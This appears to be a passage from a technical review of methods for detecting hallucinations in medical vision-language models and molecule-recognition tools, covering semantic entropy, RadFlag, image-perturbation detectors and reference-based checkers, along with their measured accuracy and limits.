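A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The software sends the same image and question several times, at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). A language model then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Fluid around the left lung" and "left pleural effusion" would count as one answer. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is:

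H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Ten answers that split 7 to 3 between two meanings have an entropy of 0.61, while ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, even if all ten are wrong. The method measures consistency, so it misses any error that the model repeats every time.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested this method on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*. They asked each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times and rejected those whose answers had high entropy. Their formula uses base-10 logarithms, which give smaller values, so a 7–3 split has an entropy of 0.27. Their stricter threshold of 0.3 is therefore quite lenient, because it accepts a question even if the 15 answers split 9 to 6.

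With this threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 that passed. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the 499 that passed. The paper's abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1, but its detailed results and its reported gain of 13.5 points both imply 68.3%.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting questions about abnormalities. VQA-Med 2019, the larger of the two datasets, has 125 questions on each of four topics: the type of scan, the viewing plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4.1 got only 12.8% of the abnormality questions right. The entropy filter kept 373 of the dataset's questions, and GPT-4.1 answered 76.1% of them correctly. Rejecting every abnormality question would have kept 375 questions and given an accuracy of 80.0%. GPT-4o was more accurate with the filter than with this rule (79.0% against 74.1%), but the filter kept only 305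 questions.

Abnormality questions are also where a doctor would most want a reliable warning. The filter passed 31 of GPT-4.1's answers to these questions, and 28 of those answers were wrong.

Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, most of it for comparing the 15 answers with one another.

### Checking a report sentence by sentence

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence of a chest X-ray report separately, so a reader can see which claims to doubt. The report-writing model produces one report at a low temperature and a set of others at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the other reports support each sentence in the first. RadFlag flags a sentence if too few reports support it, and flags the whole report if it contains several such sentences.

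The team used 300 reports to choose a cut-off at which RadFlag would flag few true sentences, and tested it on 208 others. In reports written by the model MedVersa, 73% of the flagged sentences were hallucinations, but RadFlag caught only 28% of all the hallucinated sentences. With another model, RaDialog, the figures were 71% and 24%. RadFlag also flagged whole reports. The 57 MedVersa reports it flagged averaged 4.2 hallucinations each, and the 151 that passed averaged 1.9. By these averages, more than half of the hallucinations were in reports that passed.

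The 73% also depends on how often the model hallucinates. Zhang and colleagues note that even strong models can hallucinate in about 40% of sentences. At that rate, the results imply that RadFlag wrongly flags about 7% of true sentences. If only 10% of sentences were hallucinated and RadFlag still flagged the same shares of hallucinated and true sentences, 31% of its flags would be right.

RadFlag can't detect a finding that the report leaves out, because there is no sentence to flag. It may also miss errors about which side a finding is on, because a sampled report counts as support even if it gives a slightly different severity, size or location. If half of the samples put an effusion on the left and half on the right, RadFlag may find no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues allowed these differences because models often get such details wrong at a high temperature after getting them right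 at a low one.

RadFlag worked well on sentences about medical devices and bones, but for the lungs, the heart and the lining of the lungs it flagged similar numbers of true and false sentences. GPT-4 labelled each sentence true or false by comparing it with the radiologist's report, and its labels matched clinicians' labels 84% of the time.

### Disturbing the image

Repeated sampling works poorly if a model keeps giving the answer that the text makes most likely. Vision-amplified semantic entropy is meant to detect this by adding a second round of questions with a damaged image. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to full reports by turning each claim into a question.

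UniVRSE first samples ten answers, with slight changes to the image's position and brightness that should not affect its medical meaning. It then adds noise that hides fine detail and samples ten more. If P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c in the first round and P′(c) the share in the second, the score for that meaning is:

score(c) = 2P(c) − P′(c)

The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and UniVRSE computes the entropy of those shares. An answer that stays common when the image is damaged gets a lower score, which usually brings it closer to the other answers' scores and raises the entropy.

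For example, suppose all ten answers in the first round are the same. If the noisy image splits the next ten evenly between that answer and another, the entropy is 0.37. If nine of the ten stay the same, it rises to 0.54, correctly marking the answer as more suspicious. But if all ten stay the same, there is only one group, and the entropy is 0. The formula therefore gives the lowest possible risk score to an answer that doesn't change, even though a model that ignored the image might produce such an answer.

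*VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the model's internal processing instead of the picture. As the model writes each token, VIHD hides the 10% of visual tokens that are getting the most attention. It does this only in the half of the language model's layers that draw most on the image. It then compares the normal and disturbed answers in a similar way. VIHD requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital could not use it with a commercial model through an ordinary API.

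The table shows the AUC of each method on the 200 open-ended questions in VQA-RAD. For these short answers, RadFlag's score is the share of samples that agree with the original answer. The fifth column gives UniVRSE for the first three models and vision-amplified semantic entropy for Hulu-4B.

| Tested by | Model | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | With image noise | VIHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | – |
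| Liao and colleagues | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | MedGemma-4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Hulu-4B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Adding noise helps only a little on the three older models, but a lot on Hulu-4B. RadFlag's AUC on Hulu-4B is 0.5000, the score of a detector that gives every answer the same risk. Hulu-4B's answers may have varied too little for repeated sampling to work.

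The two teams labelled hallucinations differently, which may also explain some of the gap. Chen and colleagues used GREEN, an automatic scorer trained on radiology reports. Liao and colleagues consider GREEN unreliable for other kinds of medical text and used their own method, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 compares each claim with the reference answer.

None of the methods tested by Liao and colleagues worked well on every dataset. On questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, UniVRSE had an AUC of only 0.52 with MedGemma, no better than plain semantic entropy.

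### Withholding the image

Researchers can also use image removal as an automatic check. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the range of answers a model gives with and without the image. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS), a detector for yes/no questions.

CAS records the model's answer and the probability the model gives it. It then repeats the question with no image, a black image, a noisy image and a blurred one. For each, it measures how much the support for the original answer has changed:

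shift = ln(probability with altered image) − ln(probability with real image)

If the probability falls from 95% to 50% without the image, the shift is −0.64, so the image mattered. If it falls only to 93%, the shift is −0.02, and the answer is suspect because the image made little difference. CAS feeds the shifts and three related measures, such as how often the yes-or-no answer stays the same, into a simple statistical model. The model is trained on answers already marked right or wrong and produces a risk score.

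Wu and colleagues tested seven open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. When they replaced each scan with a random one, average accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, but average confidence rose from 87% to 90%. The models kept their original answer 62% of the time, though unrelated responses would agree about half the time because there were only two possible answers.

CAS had an average AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for the entropy of repeated answers. If a hospital could tolerate errors in 5% of the answers it used, it could use 32% of all answers with CAS, but only 4% with entropy. However, CAS was trained on labelled answers by the same model to questions from the same dataset, while the entropy method used no labels. This probably explains part of CAS's lead.

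CAS is poorly suited to detecting misreadings. A model that misreads an "R" marker as an "L" has still used the image, so its answer may well change when the image is removed. CAS would then rate the wrong answer as low-risk.

An answer that stays the same when the image is swapped isn't necessarily wrong either. Some questions, such as what the liver does, have the same answer whatever the scan shows. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports that on the medical dataset SLAKE, only 258 of 10,470 answers stayed the same after the swap, and those were more accurate than the rest. It therefore doesn't use this test on SLAKE to judge confidence scores.

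The result also depends on whether researchers compare full responses or only the answers extracted from them. Some of the wording in a long response nearly always changes with the image, even if the conclusion stays the same. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested four models and found that comparing only the extracted answers reversed their ranking. On this measure, CORAL, a model that writes short answers, was the most sensitive to the image, scoring 0.698 compared with 0.518 for the baseline.

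An image can also change a model's answer for the worse. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, records whether each answer is right with and without the image. For the medical model Hulu-Med 14B, adding the image turned 8.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.7% from right to wrong. Overall accuracy was only one percentage point lower with the image, although 18.4% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

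Software can also check the image before releasing an answer. The detector from Miah and colleagues looks for a blank or noisy image, then measures how well the image matches the question and asks a VLM whether the two are related. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT-110B described a patient as lying on their back when the image was unrelated to the question. The VLM check wrongly classified the image as related, but the matching score was low, and the detector replaced the answer with a refusal. A scan of the same body part from the wrong patient would be much harder to catch, because it would match the question as well as the correct scan.

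### Detectors that need the right answer

Some detectors compare the model's output with a reference answer. Researchers can use them to score a benchmark, but a hospital can't use them on a new scan, because it doesn't have the answer yet.

HalluCXR uses a two-layer pipeline to check for errors automatically. In the first layer, a program searches the model's output for the names of findings, accounts for phrases such as "no evidence of", and compares the result with the reference labels. In the second, Gemini takes the output, the labels and the radiologist's report, and classifies each error by type and severity.

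Wang and Li validated both layers against 250 of their own annotations. The keyword search had an F1 score of 0.959. Of the outputs it flagged, 97.6% had errors, and it caught 94.3% of all outputs with errors.

Gemini's F1 score of 0.907 is almost as high but much less informative. Of the 210 outputs in this comparison, 172 contained errors. Gemini caught 171 of these, but it also flagged 34 of the 38 clean outputs. Flagging every output without reading it would give an F1 score of 0.901. Gemini may still be useful for sorting errors into types, but this test gives little evidence that it can recognise a correct answer.

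Wang and Li also found that output length can help detect errors without a reference. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Flagging outputs longer than 745 characters gave a sensitivity of 68.7% and a specificity of 89.3%. Part of the link between length and errors comes from the type of question, since differential diagnoses are both longer and more often wrong than yes/no answers. Length had an AUC of 0.78 overall, but only 0.65 among descriptions and 0.45 among yes/no answers.

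MediHallDetector, the judge model from 2024, also needs the reference answer. It marks an answer as correct or puts it in one of five error categories. The scoring system in *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* gives 1 point for a correct statement and 0 for the worst category of error, which includes reporting a disease on a normal scan. An error about location gets 0.4 and a wrong description of an organ's function gets 0.2, so placing a tumour on the wrong side would score better than misdescribing the organ's function, even though it could be far more serious for a surgeon.

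### Checking a molecule

Chemistry allows stricter checks because a molecule has to obey rules that software can test. A program first tries to read the SMILES string and rejects it if a bracket is missing or a ring doesn't close. It then checks valence, the number of bonds each atom can form, and rejects structures with impossible atoms, such as an uncharged carbon with five bonds. These checks catch garbled output quickly, but they miss most plausible misreadings because those are still valid molecules.

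A program can redraw the predicted structure, and a person or another program can compare the result with the original. If the recognition tool recorded each atom's position, the first program can lay the new drawing over the original. Otherwise, the two drawings may differ in layout, or even in which bond has a wedge, and still show the same molecule. If the VLM that read the original also compares the two drawings, it may repeat its mistake.

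Another option is to run two recognition tools and accept a structure only if both produce the same canonical SMILES. This works only if the tools tend to make different mistakes. It also leaves many drawings for a chemist to check. On the journal drawings in MolRecBench-Wild, MolScribe got 41% right and DECIMER 23%, so the two could agree on the correct structure for at most 23% of them.

The same trade-off appears with scans. Wang and Li combined their six chest X-ray models by accepting a finding only if at least three reported it. Compared with accepting any finding reported by at least one model, this lowered the fabrication rate from 32.9% to 5.4% but raised the omission rate from 12.4% to 53.0%. Some of the models also tended to fail on the same questions, which makes their agreement less informative.

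Double-Check, a method in *OCSU* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), makes a single tool re-examine parts of a drawing where its confidence is low. It builds on MolScribe, which predicts the atoms first and then the bonds between them. If the tool's confidence in an atom is below 0.8, Double-Check hides the rest of the drawing, encodes the area around that atom again and combines the result with the original encoding. Fan and colleagues focus on atoms because they consider bonds, which come in only a few types, easier to predict.

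The benefit was small. On 331 drawings from American Chemical Society journals, exact-match accuracy rose from 71.3% to 71.6%, a gain of one drawing. On 29,228 slightly distorted patent drawings, it rose from 65.0% to 66.4%. Double-Check also shares MolScribe's design and much of its training data, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that a structure is right.

The table shows how these checks and the earlier ones apply to the misread aspirin, which has the acid group on the wrong corner of the ring.

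| Check | Would it catch the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and valence | No | The wrong structure is a valid molecule |
| Repeated sampling | Only if the answers vary | Ten copies of the same wrong string have an entropy of 0 |
| Withholding the drawing | Probably not | The model used the drawing, so its answer is likely to change without it |
| Second look at unclear atoms | Probably not | Every atom is right, and the error is in a bond |
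| Redrawing | Yes, with a careful comparison | The acid group joins the ring at a different corner |
| Agreement between tools | Yes, unless both make the same error | The two canonical strings differ |

### Moving to another model or hospital

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. According to the counts in Wienholt and colleagues' study, the same entropy threshold caught 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but only 50% of GPT-4.1's. They recommend setting the threshold separately for each model. Zhang and colleagues had to do this for RadFlag. They also used a temperature of 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog to get sufficiently varied reports.

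Repeated sampling could be less useful on newer models if they repeat their errors more consistently. The results on Hulu-4B suggest this, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. The only large commercial models in these tests of sampling and image comparison are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are both now old, so the tests don't measure sensitivity for GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models.

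Changing the dataset can affect a check's performance as much as changing the model. With the medical model Lingshu-7B, CAS had an AUC of 0.88 on SLAKE but 0.68 on VQA-RAD. RadFlag and the HalluCXR pipeline both used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which come from one hospital in Boston, so their results don't show how well they would work where radiologists write reports differently or see different diseases.

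A detector with the same sensitivity may accept less reliable answers when the model makes more errors. Wienholt and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 206 images from routine hospital examinations. The filter caught about half of the wrong answers on both these images and VQA-Med. But GPT-4.1 was wrong on 66% of the questions about the hospital images, compared with 37% on VQA-Med. As a result, 55% of the accepted answers about the hospital images were wrong, compared with 24% on VQA-Med.

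A hospital would therefore need to test a detector on its own scans, and again whenever it changed the model. This takes a lot of expert labelling. If experts check 500 outputs and 10% are wrong, the hospital has only 50 errors from which to estimate sensitivity. An estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.
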